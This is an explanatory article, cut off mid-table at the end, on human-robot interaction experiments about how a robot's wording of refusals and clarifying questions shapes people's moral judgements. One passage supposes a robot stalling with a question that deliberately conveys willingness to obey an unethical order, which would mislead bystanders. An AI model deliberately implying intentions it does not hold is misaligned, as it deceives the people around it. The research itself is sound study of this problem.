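# How the wording of a robot's refusal affects people's moral norms and their view of the robot

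## What happens when a person gives a robot an unethical command?

People will sometimes give robots spoken instructions that the robots ought not to follow, whether out of malice, ignorance or curiosity. A reply in which the robot declines is called a refusal, "command rejection" or "noncompliance" in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with each other. Since about 2018, a small group of researchers in the field has run experiments on whether the wording of a refusal changes what people think of the robot and how acceptable they find the commanded act.

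One of their scenes runs as follows. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, is teaching two students the game Battleship. One student takes a phone call and leaves the room. The other asks Pepper whether a wallet belongs to the absent student, and then asks the robot to check it for money. Jackson, Wen and Williams, in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), filmed this request with two different replies. Related experiments suggest two more, so a robot in Pepper's place could answer in at least four ways:

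- A clarification request, which asks which of several possible meanings the speaker intended. With two wallets on the table, it might be "The one on the left or the one on the right?"
- A question that hints at disapproval: "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?"
- A plain refusal: "I can't look in other people's wallets."
- A rebuke, which openly tells the speaker that the request was wrong: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

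The films contained only the disapproving question and the rebuke. The clarification request and the plain refusal follow the pattern of replies in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), which tested or proposed them for a different scene. In that scene, a person tells Pepper to knock over a laboratory computer.

A robot whose software forbids it to touch the wallet could still give any of the four responses, but they differ in what they convey about the request. The clarification request contains no objection, and a listener may take it as willingness to comply, since the answer would matter only to someone who meant to go ahead. The disapproving question casts doubt on the request while leaving the student room to drop it. The plain refusal closes the matter but concerns only the robot's own conduct, whereas the rebuke addresses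 the student's conduct.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues point out in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (2021) that a person who tells a robot to do wrong has already broken the rule against asking others to do wrong. A robot can therefore object to the act it was told to perform or to the request itself, and objecting to the request puts far more blame on the speaker.

### Deciding to refuse and wording the refusal

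Researchers treat the decision to refuse and the wording of the refusal as separate problems. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz addressed the decision by proposing five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it. The robot must know how to carry out the command, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its role must oblige it to obey this speaker, and the act must not violate any norm. They demonstrated this with a small Nao robot on a desk. It declined a person's command to walk off the edge because there was no support ahead, but walked after the person promised to catch it.

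A scheme like this supplies a verdict and a reason, but it does not settle how strongly a robot should object to theft. Jackson and colleagues criticized the earlier work for dealing much more with whether to refuse than with how. A correct verdict can be very poorly worded. For example, the researchers quote an accurate but unnatural reply from an older system for explaining impossible tasks, which opens with "The problematic goal comes from the statement" and then lists the conflicting instructions.

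In the robot software that Jackson and Williams examined for their 2019 experiment, the language component generated a clarification request as soon as it detected an ambiguity, before the software checked the command against moral rules. The robot's eventual decision might be sound, but people in the room would already have heard it ask which computer to knock over.

A robot's response to an unethical command may affect people's morals because people seem to treat talking robots, to some degree, as social and moral agents, which can behave well or badly and whose reactions matter. *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) gathers evidence for this. People apply politeness norms even to computers, and behave socially towards Roomba vacuum cleaners. They expect a robot that speaks to know more about social customs than a mute one,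 and they blame robots for bad actions. Jackson and Williams call this agency "perceived" to leave open whether robots have it. They also grant that people may blame a robot less than they would a person, and judge it by different moral standards.

An experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, which Briggs and colleagues summarise, comes closest to testing a robot's refusal. Participants watched a Nao robot finish building a red tower of drink cans and then had to tell it to knock towers down. The robot obeyed for the other towers, but for the red one it protested, eventually with displays of distress, and would give in only after three repeated requests. When it protested, nearly all the participants who had not left the red tower until last sent it to another tower, and between a third and a half ended the task before it gave in. So people do take a robot's refusal into account. It is less clear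 whether they took it as a moral judgement, since they could have felt sorry for the robot or read the protest as a hint about the rules of the experiment.

Theorists disagree about what explains such behaviour. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) sets out three accounts. The first is that people place robots in a new category, distinct from both living agents and ordinary machines. The second is that people treat a social robot as an interactive depiction of an agent, perhaps a little as they treat a character on a stage. The third, from Jackson and Williams, is that talking robots occupy a niche that gives them unusual social and moral standing. All three predict that a robot's words will be persuasive, so experiments on wording cannot decide between them. The early experiments on clarification requests also cannot show whether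 a robot has more or less influence than a human would, because they never put a human in the robot's place, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge in their paper on perceived agency.

### Norms, severity and face

A norm is a rule of behaviour that the members of a group share, such as the rule against going through other people's belongings. A norm violation is an act, or a request for an act, that breaks such a rule. Its severity is how wrong people judge it to be. Briggs and colleagues suspect that severity combines how important the norm is with how far the act departs from it, and that a robot may need to treat these separately. Stealing money and stealing a single french fry break the same norm, but stealing money departs further from it. The norm against cheating in a casual game is probably less important to most people than the norm against theft.

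Mott, Smith and colleagues stress in *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026) that a group has to maintain and enforce its norms continually, and that a weak response to a violation can come across as approval. For example, when someone makes a cruel remark at dinner and everyone carries on eating, those present learn something about what the group will tolerate. If people count a robot as part of the group, its reaction should also influence what they learn. People treating robots socially doesn't establish that a robot's reply can strengthen or weaken a norm, so the researchers test this hypothesis using ratings of perceived permissibility, or how acceptable an act would be.

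A robot that speaks up for a moral norm may break the norm of politeness. Researchers describe this conflict using the theory in Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 book on politeness. The theory centers on face, the public self-image that a person wants to keep. Positive face is the wish for approval of oneself and what one wants, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. A face-threatening act is an utterance that damages either of these, and face threat is the degree of the damage. Much of politeness consists of ways to reduce face threat, such as hinting at a criticism instead of stating it outright.

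The size of the threat depends on the two people's difference in power, their social distance, and how much the request or topic imposes. Asking to borrow a manager's or a stranger's car is a much greater threat than asking a friend for a pen. In the Battleship films, viewers saw the robot and the student as near-equals who knew each other but were not close. Jackson and colleagues found that viewing order did not affect these impressions, so they attributed the differences in perceived harshness to the utterances.

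In the wallet example, the student's command threatens the hearer's negative face because it is an attempt to direct what the hearer does. This would matter with a human hearer, but Jackson and colleagues disregard it here because they treat robots as having no face to lose. A moral refusal threatens the student's positive face because it expresses disapproval of the wish behind the command. It may also threaten the student's negative face. Briggs and colleagues note that a refusal obstructs what the speaker was trying to do. According to *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response* (2022), calling out a violation can seem like an attempt to control the violator, as well as making that person look bad in front of others.

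In these terms, the rebuke carries a high face threat and the disapproving question a low one. A clarification request carries almost no threat to the student's positive face. This is a problem because someone who has just proposed going through a classmate's wallet would welcome a reply without disapproval. Copying whatever a tactful person would say may not suit a robot either, since Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found in *What a Thing to Say!* that people expect a robot to adjust its politeness but do not expect it to mimic human manners strictly.

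### Who ran the experiments

Most of this research comes from the MIRRORLab at the Colorado School of Mines, and Tom Williams is an author on nearly all the papers. Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University and Gordon Briggs at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory are frequent collaborators. Other groups work on related questions. For example, Hanson and colleagues cite Malle and Phillips's finding that robots preserved trust better when they justified a hard moral choice by appealing to norms than when they gave a correct causal explanation. But the 2026 replication by Mott and colleagues, with 200 online participants, came from the same laboratory as the original study.

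Most participants watched short videos of scripted exchanges and then filled in rating scales. Jackson and Williams (2020) explain in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* that they could not ethically make participants ask a robot for something the participants believed to be immoral. Samples were modest, with 58 people for the Battleship films and 80 for the 2020 experiment, in which an office worker tells Pepper to steal a cash box. In some early studies, people only read the dialogue. In the 2024 study, 31 students from an engineering university watched a robot in person, but the scene was still scripted. The ratings therefore mostly record what a bystander thinks moments after hearing the reply. Someone who gave the order in earnest and was rebuked might well feel differently.

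### How to read a Bayes factor

The Mines researchers report many of their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data if there is an effect, divided by the probability of the same data if there is none:

BF = P(data | effect) / P(data | no effect)

The odds a reader should give the effect afterwards are the odds they gave it beforehand multiplied by this number. The table shows how three values would change the odds for a reader who began undecided and for one who began doubtful.

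| Bayes factor | How to read it | Belief in the effect, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | strong evidence for an effect | 99.7% | 97% |
| 1.4 | almost no evidence either way | 58% | 13% |
| 0.05 | strong evidence against an effect | 5% | 0.6% |

A Bayes factor below 1 is easiest to interpret by taking its reciprocal. The reciprocal of 0.05 is 20, so the data are 20 times more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. Conventional significance tests cannot provide evidence for no effect, because failing to find a significant difference is not in itself evidence that no difference exists.

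The Battleship experiment produced Bayes factors across most of this range. When the student asked only for a hint about the game, Jackson and colleagues found a factor of 322.6 for the rebuke being harsher than the disapproving question. They found a factor of 1.43, which is almost no evidence, for the disapproving question being about as harsh as the hint request deserved. The factor was 0.142 for the robot's reply by itself changing how severe viewers judged the request to be. This means the data were about seven times more likely if the reply made no difference, which is respectable evidence against an effect, though weaker than a factor of 0.05 would be.

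The researchers attach conventional labels to Bayes factors: "decisive" above 100, "strong" for a value such as 18.7, and "anecdotal" for one just under 3. They sometimes report the factor in favour of no effect, so it helps to check which hypothesis is in the numerator. The factor doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the computer experiment, Jackson and Williams found a factor of 309.6 for the claim that the clarification request raised people's own ratings of permissibility. They separately estimated the size of the effect at about one standard deviation, with a plausible range from roughly 0.5 to 1.6. A Bayes factor also can't identify a cause. Jackson and Williams concede that the human's command, or simply hearing twice about knocking over a computer, might have raised the ratings without any influence from the robot.

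## Why can a clarifying question sound like willingness to obey, and how can a robot avoid it?

A robot may ask which of two computers to knock over even when its software forbids it from damaging either one, because it asks for clarification before checking whether the command is morally permissible. Jackson and Williams identified this order in DIARC (Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection), a software architecture for robots. In 2022 they knew of no other architecture that could both check commands against moral rules and ask for clarification.

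Suppose that a person in a room with two students, Alice and Bob, tells a robot, "I'd like you to punch the student." DIARC handles the command in five stages:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A parser reads the text word by word and builds a logical formula from it, here roughly want(human, did(self, punch(X))). It also marks "the student" as the phrase that identifies X.
3. Inference of intent works out what the speaker is after when the words are indirect. "Can you get the ball?" has the form of a yes-or-no question, and a set of rules turns it into a request to fetch the ball.
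4. Reference resolution searches what the robot sees and remembers for people or objects that X could stand for. It estimates how probable each match is and discards the improbable ones.
5. The moral check, inside the component that manages the robot's goals, determines whether obeying would involve a forbidden action or a forbidden state of affairs. If it would not, the robot can start to plan and act.

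If reference resolution leaves a single candidate, the command goes straight to the moral check and the robot can refuse. When two candidates remained, DIARC before 2020 immediately generated the question "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" and ran the moral check only after the person answered.

This design was sensible in some ways. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) explain in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* that the robot asks its clarifying question immediately for efficiency, and because the moral check evaluates actions and the system has no action to evaluate until it knows who or what the command refers to. Designers also had harmless commands in mind. When a person asks for "the cup" and there are two, a question takes a few seconds, while fetching the wrong cup means another trip across the room and back.

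The researchers sometimes write that the question comes before any inference of what the speaker intends, which seems to contradict the third stage. Jackson and Williams explain in a footnote to their 2019 paper that some inference does happen earlier, but it is shallow and unconnected to moral reasoning. The rules can establish that "I'd like you to" introduces a request without establishing that the request is for an assault.

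### From a question to an implied yes

The person in the example answers that they mean Alice, and the robot replies that it cannot punch Alice because doing so is forbidden. Although the robot refuses, the exchange still leaves a bad impression of its intentions. Tom Williams raised the general worry in a short 2018 conference report, and the later papers explain it with a theory from the philosophy of language.

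The theory is Paul Grice's account of implicature, which is what a listener infers from an utterance beyond its literal words. Grice observed that conversation is usually cooperative to some degree. His cooperative principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* presents it, is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Two of the more specific maxims under it, which the course handout *Grice's System* lists, matter here. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the maxim of quantity is to be as informative as required and no more.

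Listeners use these maxims to fill gaps. A driver who mentions that he has run out of petrol and hears "There's a garage round the corner" will take it that the garage is open, because the remark would otherwise be beside the point. Applied to the robot's question, the same reasoning runs:

1. A cooperative partner who receives a command asks a question about it only if the answer bears on what happens next.
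2. The robot has asked whether the person means Alice or Bob.
3. If the robot would refuse to punch either student, the answer has no bearing on what happens next, because a refusal follows in both cases.
4. The robot is a cooperative partner.
5. Therefore there is at least one student whom the robot would punch.

Jackson and Williams base the argument on Grice's maxims of relevance and quantity, since a pointless question asks for irrelevant information, and for more information than the exchange requires. They stretch the maxim of quantity a little by applying it to information a speaker requests, since Grice's wording concerns information a speaker gives. The argument doesn't depend on this extension, because relevance applies to questions as readily as to statements.

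The form of the conclusion explains why the later refusal does not repair the damage. The listener has inferred that the robot would punch Alice or would punch Bob. Refusing to punch Alice removes half of that and leaves the other half standing:

would punch Alice, or would punch Bob  
would not punch Alice  
therefore would punch Bob

Jackson and Williams claim only that the refusal fails to negate the implied willingness to punch Bob. Taken strictly, the logic gives a worse result, since a listener who was unsure which student was at risk can now work it out. But a real listener might take the robot's reason, "because it is forbidden", to cover punching anybody, then decide that the question was pointless after all and drop the assumption that the robot was being cooperative.

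A speaker can also explicitly cancel an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone's wording suggests doubt about whether they see something red, but they can cancel that suggestion by adding that they don't mean to imply any doubt. The robot could similarly say, "I wouldn't punch either of them." But if it says this two turns after its question, the person is misinformed in the meantime, and a bystander who leaves after the question never hears it.

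Williams and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion from a different theory. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that every speech act carries four claims: that the utterance is comprehensible, its content is true, it is appropriate, and the speaker is truthful about their intentions. On this view, "Do you mean the red mug or the blue mug?" is truthful about intentions only if the speaker intends to bring one of the mugs and does not know which. The robot has no such intention yet. It asks in order to find out what "the mug" refers to, so that it can continue processing the sentence.

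The two theories suggest different fixes. If a clarifying question misleads people because it misstates the robot's aim, a question that states the aim correctly should be harmless. Some older systems asked questions of this kind, such as "What do the words 'the mug' refer to?" On Grice's account, that wording would help much less, because a robot that intends to refuse still has no use for the answer. The Mines experiments on clarification used questions beginning with "Do you mean" or "Should I", so they don't show which account is right.

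### Questions that do not imply a yes

The weakest premise in the argument is that a partner asks only when the answer matters. People also ask questions for other reasons. A cashier ordered to empty the till might ask "Which one?" to gain time, with no intention of opening either. This is a counterexample to the conclusion, since the cashier asks without being willing to obey. But the stalling works only because the robber makes the usual inference that the cashier is about to comply. A robot that stalled this way would convey willingness on purpose, and bystanders still wouldn't know that it was unwilling.

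Questions that express disbelief are more promising. *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?* (Jackson and Williams, 2018) proposes "Do you really want me to destroy a computer?" as a reply to a command that is both ambiguous and unethical. This question draws attention to the act itself rather than to which computer the person means. The answer is useful even to a robot that would never comply, because a "no" shows that the robot misheard or misunderstood.

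A "yes" is more awkward. People are used to software that asks whether they really want to delete a file and then deletes it once they confirm, so they could take the robot's question as a last step before obedience. They could be right, depending on the machine. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) lists a chain of command among the things a machine able to disobey would need, so that the user can override its objection and make it carry out the order. From such a machine, "Do you really want me to?" correctly implies that a firm "yes" will be enough. The disapproving question from the Battleship films avoids the problem by asking about the person's right to make the request.

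A robot may also ask because it has not decided whether to obey. Briggs and colleagues point out that a robot can be uncertain whether a command violates a norm, how serious the violation is, or whether the person realises what they are asking, so it may need to ask clarifying questions before responding. In a boxing gym, "punch the student" could be acceptable if the student is Alice, who is wearing gloves and a head guard, but not if it is Bob, who is holding the towels. Asking which student the person means then helps the robot decide whether the punch is acceptable. The question implies only that the robot has not ruled out the act, not that it is willing to do it.

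That is a fair description of DIARC when it asked its question, since its moral check had not yet run. It would still be alarming to learn this about a partner in an ordinary classroom, where nobody needs to know the student's name before deciding whether to obey. So the inference from question to willingness should be strongest when the command is most obviously wrong, and weaker when a decent person might hesitate over it.

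Listeners could also reject the premise that the robot is cooperative in Grice's sense. Someone who knows that robots ask such questions automatically has no reason to infer from them that the robot is willing to obey. Jackson and Williams anticipated this in 2019 and asked participants how much experience they had with robots and AI, in case the experienced ones took the implication to be accidental. Experience made no discernible difference, but only six of the 58 participants rated theirs at or above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, so the study had little chance of detecting one.

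Even if every premise holds, the argument only explains what people believe about the robot. The early experiments also found that people came to see the act as more acceptable themselves, which the argument does not explain. Jackson and Williams offer three possibilities in their 2018 paper. People might infer that destroying important equipment is permissible, that the robot knows the computers aren't actually important, or that whoever built the robot had a good reason to let it destroy computers. Only the first inference weakens the norm. Someone who decides that the computers must be scrap can hold the same norm as before and think it does not apply to those computers.

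### Checking every reading before speaking

In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, posted online in 2020 and published in a journal in 2022, Jackson and Williams moved the moral check ahead of the question. Their algorithm takes over whenever reference resolution returns more than one candidate, and works as follows:

1. It lists the possible readings of the command as actions. With two boxes in view, "Could you please point to the box?" becomes did(self, pointTo(box1)) and did(self, pointTo(box2)).
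2. For each reading, it makes a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge and of the state of the world, and simulates the action in that copy, where nothing real can happen.
3. If the simulation finds no obstacle, the reading goes on a list of acceptable readings. Otherwise it goes on a list of unacceptable ones, together with the reason.
4. The robot's reply depends on how many acceptable readings there are. If there are none, the robot explains for each reading why it cannot comply. If there is one, the robot announces that it assumes the person meant that one, and begins. If there are several, it asks which of them the person meant and leaves the unacceptable ones out of the question.

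The simulation models causes and effects but not physics, and it assumes that each action succeeds, so it does not predict accidents such as the robot falling over. It searches for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal, then checks that no action is forbidden or leads to a forbidden state and that the necessary conditions hold in the robot's surroundings. An "acceptable" reading therefore has to be possible as well as permitted. The robot's question also leaves out any reading the robot does not know how to carry out, which Jackson and Williams expect to save time and make the robot seem more competent.

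With the algorithm, the robot asks a clarifying question only when it is prepared to act on any of the answers it offers. In Grice's terms, the listener still infers from the question that the robot is willing to obey, but that inference is now correct.

Jackson and Williams demonstrated the algorithm on a simulated robot with five objects in view: a red notebook, a green notebook, a plastic vase, a fragile vase and a mug. They gave it two rules. Destroying anything is a forbidden action, and having fetched the fragile vase is a forbidden state, perhaps because the robot is too clumsy to carry it.

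| Command | Acceptable readings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the mug" | the only one | says "Okay" and gets the mug |
| "Destroy the mug" | none | refuses |
| "Get the notebook" | both notebooks | asks whether the person wants the green one or the red one |
| "Destroy the notebook" | none | refuses for each notebook and waits |
| "Destroy the vase" | none | refuses for each vase and waits |
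| "Get the vase" | the plastic vase | states its assumption and gets the plastic vase |

The commands about the mug are unambiguous, so they skip the algorithm and go straight to the ordinary moral check. The old and new systems differ most on the command to destroy the notebook. The old system would have asked which notebook to destroy. With the algorithm, the robot answers, "I believe that I cannot destroy the green notebook because destroy is forbidden action", and then says the same about the red one. Because the refusal covers both notebooks, it doesn't suggest that the robot is willing to destroy either. It also lets the person explain if they meant something else, so it can serve as a clarification request.

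When told "Get the vase", the robot replies, "I am assuming you want me to get the plastic vase." It adds, "I cannot get the fragile vase because it requires a forbidden state", and sets off without waiting for an answer.

### What the remedy costs

The most debatable part of the design is that the robot sets off without waiting for confirmation. Jackson and Williams considered having it first ask "Do you want me to get the plastic vase?" but rejected this because it would slow down people acting in good faith, who probably meant the permissible reading anyway. They concede that people do not always act in good faith, since even children have abused robots. But a malicious person gains nothing, because the robot will assume only an action that has already passed the moral check.

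The assumption can still be wrong in a harmless way. If the person wanted a third vase that the robot cannot see, they will get the plastic vase instead. Jackson and Williams accept this as a minor drawback, and recommend asking first in settings where a mistake would be expensive or damaging.

The vase example may be less favourable to the design than the paper suggests. Assuming good faith makes it unlikely that someone wants a notebook destroyed, but not that they want the fragile vase. That request isn't immoral, and the person may not know that the robot isn't allowed to carry the vase. The wording makes the two vases equally likely, and they remain so if the person doesn't know the rule, so in that case the robot will fetch the wrong one about half the time. The person can still object before the robot returns, because it states its assumption aloud.

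The number of readings matters as well. Jackson and Williams note that when a command has tens of impermissible readings and one permissible one, it makes less sense to assume the permissible one. A simple calculation shows how quickly the assumption can fail. Suppose that a person is only a tenth as likely to mean any particular forbidden object as to mean the permitted one. With n forbidden objects, the probability that they meant the permitted one is

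P = 1 / (1 + 0.1n)

This is 91% with one forbidden object and 25% with 30. A robot that counted only the acceptable readings would behave the same way in both cases.

The wording is another drawback. "Destroy is forbidden action" sounds unnatural, and a reply that addresses each possible meaning in turn gets longer with each additional notebook. Viewers in the human test still rated a refusal in this style as more appropriate than the old clarification question. The robot in that test declined to steal either of two cash boxes, and Jackson and Williams suggest that it could simply say, "I cannot steal because it is forbidden."

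A short version like this is accurate only when the rule has no exceptions. If a robot may hit a baseball but not a person, "I cannot hit" misstates its rules. If it refuses only for the particular objects in front of it, people may wonder about other objects. In their 2019 paper, Jackson and Williams look for a refusal less specific than "I cannot knock over either of these two computers" but less general than "I cannot damage things", and settle on "I cannot damage laboratory equipment." To produce that sentence, a robot needs to identify which general rule the command would break, and it can't do that from a list of forbidden acts alone.

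A more basic limitation is that the list sorts acts into forbidden and permitted, with nothing in between. It ignores severity, so it treats stealing a french fry the same as stealing a cash box. It also can't easily handle acts that are wrong only at certain times. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* gives the examples of a robot guide dog, which should not obey "go" when it is unsafe to move, and a nurse robot, which should put off a request for water while another patient is in distress. A list of forbidden acts could not include fetching water, which is usually fine. A programmer could write some of these cases into DIARC as forbidden states or as conditions that an action must meet, but would have to think of them in advance. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that robots will need a richer form of moral reasoning. By 2022 they had connected DIARC to a planner that takes norms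 into account and a program that recognises what kind of place the robot is in.

The algorithm also fails on very vague commands, but for a different reason: they have too many readings to list in a reply and perhaps too many to simulate. In a room with ten things and ten places, "Take the thing to the place" has a hundred. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot could check two or three of the most likely readings, mention those that pass, and add "or did you mean something else?" Alternatively, it could name the phrases it failed to understand, as in "I do not know what is meant by 'the thing'". They like this option because it requires no simulation, but skipping simulation can also bring back the original problem. If the command was "Destroy the thing" and the robot may not destroy anything, then asking what "the thing" is again requests information that the robot has no use for.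 A robot could avoid this by checking the verb before it asks about the noun, at least where the action is forbidden whatever its object.

The algorithm also handles only ambiguity about what a phrase refers to. "Can you punch Shaun?" might be a question about the robot's abilities or a request to hit him, and a speech recogniser can confuse "brake" with "break". Each earlier stage passes on only its best guess, so the alternatives never reach the moral check. Jackson and Williams expect that their method would handle these cases too if the earlier stages passed on several plausible readings.

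## Does a robot's reply change what people judge permissible?

Grice's account covers what people infer about the robot, but not any change in their own view of the act. In four experiments published between 2018 and 2022, the Mines researchers measured both what people thought the robot considered permissible and what they considered permissible themselves. Both ratings were higher in every experiment when the robot asked for clarification. However, the researchers changed what they compared this with over the course of the experiments, and each comparison leaves a different explanation open.

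### Reading about an order to destroy a computer

For the first experiment, Williams and colleagues recruited 47 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined a robot with rudimentary ethical training standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. They rated, from 1 to 7, whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers, whether the robot would think it permissible, and whether it would obey if they told it to. They then imagined telling the robot "Destroy the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Afterward, they answered the same questions again.

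| Question | Average before | Average after | Bayes factor for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible? | 2.38 | 3.83 | 1069 |
| Does the robot think it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 | 1319 |
| Would the robot obey? | 4.15 | 5.17 | 1099 |

All three averages rose by at least a point, but people's own ratings still ended slightly below the midpoint of 4. The average participant went from thinking the act wrong to being roughly undecided. Participants also disagreed more than before, as the standard deviation of their own ratings grew from 1.8 to 2.4. The largest possible value on this scale is about 3, which would require half the people to choose each extreme. Some participants probably changed their minds a great deal while others hardly changed theirs.

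Before the exchange, people rated the robot's obedience just above the midpoint, even though their ratings of how permissible the robot would find the act were below it. They seem to have thought that the robot might well do something it considered wrong if a person told it to. Someone who believed this could take a clarification request as a sign that the robot would obey, without concluding that it approved of the act.

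The experiment had no control group, so all 47 people read the same exchange. They answered the same questions twice in about four minutes, with only the exchange in between, so some may have guessed that it was supposed to change their answers. Williams and colleagues cite a finding that the median Mechanical Turk worker had completed more than 300 studies. People with that much practice are probably good at guessing what a researcher hopes to see.

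Williams and colleagues did not believe that the first round of questions had primed people to react to a clarification request. Later in 2018, though, Jackson and Williams treated this as a real possibility and ran the experiment again with a control group. Of 60 new participants, 31 read the order to destroy the computer and 29 read "Inspect the computer". In both versions the robot asked which computer the person meant. The researchers then compared how much the ratings had risen in each group:

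effect = (after − before, "destroy" group) − (after − before, "inspect" group)

This subtraction removes anything that influences both groups equally, including the effect of answering twice or of hearing a robot ask any clarifying question. The ratings still rose more in the "destroy" group, with a Bayes factor of about 9,400 for the view people attributed to the robot and 107 for their own.

The control group can't account for every kind of guessing about what the researchers want. Only participants who read about an order to destroy a computer, rather than inspect it, have reason to suspect that the researchers want them to change their opinion about destroying one.

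### Watching Pepper on film

In both text studies, people had to imagine the robot and their own part in the conversation. Participants in the 2019 experiment instead watched films of a real robot talking to someone else. Jackson and Williams first showed 58 people a 15-second film in which a person asks the robot, Pepper, whether Dan's experiment is still running. Pepper gestures towards one of two computers and answers that the experiment has been running all night. The film introduced the robot and made clear that the computers mattered, since knocking one over could ruin a colleague's work.

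Participants then rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and whether the robot would think so. Before hearing any order to do this, they were firmly against it. Their own ratings probably averaged between 1.8 and 2.6 out of 7, and the ratings they expected from the robot between 2.4 and 3.4.

Next, the researchers randomly assigned 29 people to each of two ten-second films. In one, the person says "Please inspect the computer", and in the other, "Please knock over the computer". In both, Pepper asks whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then repeated the two ratings.

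The ratings rose more among people who had seen the order to knock over a computer, with Bayes factors of 331 for the robot's supposed view and 310 for people's own. Both differences were about one standard deviation. If the changes in rating follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen person from the "knock over" group would show a larger rise than one from the "inspect" group about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Across the researchers' plausible range for the effect on people's own views, this figure runs from 63% to 87%.

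A second analysis, called analysis of covariance, approached the data differently. Instead of subtracting the first rating from the second, Jackson and Williams used the first to predict the second, then tested whether the prediction improved when they also took account of which film the person had seen. For people's own views, the model with both pieces of information had a Bayes factor of 277,825, and the model with only the first rating had one of 74.3. Dividing them gives the evidence that the film added:

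277,825 / 74.3 ≈ 3,737

The same calculation for the robot's supposed view gives about 16,500.

Jackson and Williams also checked whether the films had replicated the controlled text study. An ordinary Bayes factor in these papers compares "no effect" with an alternative that allows for a wide range of effects, large and small, in both directions. For a replication Bayes factor, the researchers replaced that alternative with the effect sizes that the text study had made plausible. They obtained 1,774 for the robot's supposed view and 2,104 for people's own. These are higher than the ordinary factors of 331 and 310 because the effects in the films were about the size expected from the text study, and a matching result is stronger evidence for a specific prediction than for a broad one.

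This was a fairly demanding check, since the researchers had changed the medium, the robot, the act and the participant's role. In the text study people imagined giving the order, while in the films they overheard someone else give it. Even so, the two "violation" groups reacted alike. The Bayes factor for a difference between them was 0.3 on both questions, so the data were about three times more likely if there was no difference. Jackson and Williams cautiously suggest that a robot may influence bystanders as much as the person it addresses. However, the evidence is weak, and imagining telling a robot to destroy a computer is very different from doing it.

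The laboratory that ran the original study also ran the replication. When Jackson and Williams summarised the evidence for the effect in their 2022 paper, they cited three studies, all their own.

### The order or the reply

The main weakness of the 2019 experiment is that the two groups heard different orders as well as different questions. Jackson and Williams concede that the order itself could have raised the ratings. The controlled text study has the same weakness, so the high replication factors don't show whether the orders or the questions were responsible.

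The order alone could plausibly have this effect. The person in the films seems at home in the laboratory, knows Dan, and is on good terms with the robot. When somebody like that says "please knock over the computer" in an ordinary voice, a viewer may well assume there is a reason. In the text studies, participants imagined giving the strange order themselves and may have invented a justification for it. An order to inspect a computer prompts neither thought, so the control group can't be used to measure how much either one contributed.

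Familiarity could also have raised the ratings. Everyone encountered the idea of knocking over a computer in the first set of questions, but only one group then heard it twice more, once from the person and once from Pepper.

Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let b be the average rating before the exchange, c the rating that people would give after the order but before any reply, and q the rating after the clarification request. Then

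q − b = (c − b) + (q − c)

The first bracket is the effect of the order and the second is the effect of the robot's reply. The researchers measured b and q but not c, so they could not divide the rise between the two effects.

### One order, two replies

In their next experiment, Jackson and Williams kept the order the same and showed 80 people one of two films set in an office. A person arrives, learns from Pepper that nobody else is in yet, and decides that anyone working alone deserves a bonus. The person then gives the order, "Pepper, can you go steal the cash box for me?"

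In one film, Pepper asks whether the person means the green cash box or the red one. In the other, it says that it cannot steal either box because "'steal' is forbidden action". The algorithm that checks every reading generates this second reply. Viewers then used sliders from "impermissible" to "permissible" to rate whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to comply, and whether the robot would think so.

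Viewers who heard the robot ask which box to steal rated compliance as more permissible than viewers who heard it refuse. The Bayes factor was 18.7 for viewers' own view and 12,924 for the view they attributed to the robot. The robot received the same order in both films, so the order cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the series that a robot's reply matters at all, and it leaves little doubt that people who hear the question think the robot is more willing to steal than people who hear the refusal do.

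The evidence about people's own views is much weaker. The researchers reported a Bayes factor of 18.7 from a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, whereas their 2019 tests were two-sided. When the result goes in the predicted direction, a one-sided Bayes factor can be up to twice the two-sided one, so a two-sided test would have given at least 9.35. A reader who initially gave the effect a 50% chance of being real would raise that to about 95% with a Bayes factor of 18.7, or about 90% with 9.35. A reader who started at 10% would reach 68% or 51%.

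The design also has a gap of its own. The researchers took no ratings before the exchange, and no group heard the order without a reply. If f is the rating after a refusal, the experiment measured

q − f = (q − c) + (c − f)

The first bracket is again the effect of the question, and the second is how far the refusal pulled ratings down. Once more nobody measured c. Two invented sets of ratings show what this allows:

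| | Before | After the order | After the question | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order raises ratings and a refusal lowers them again | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| The question raises ratings | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

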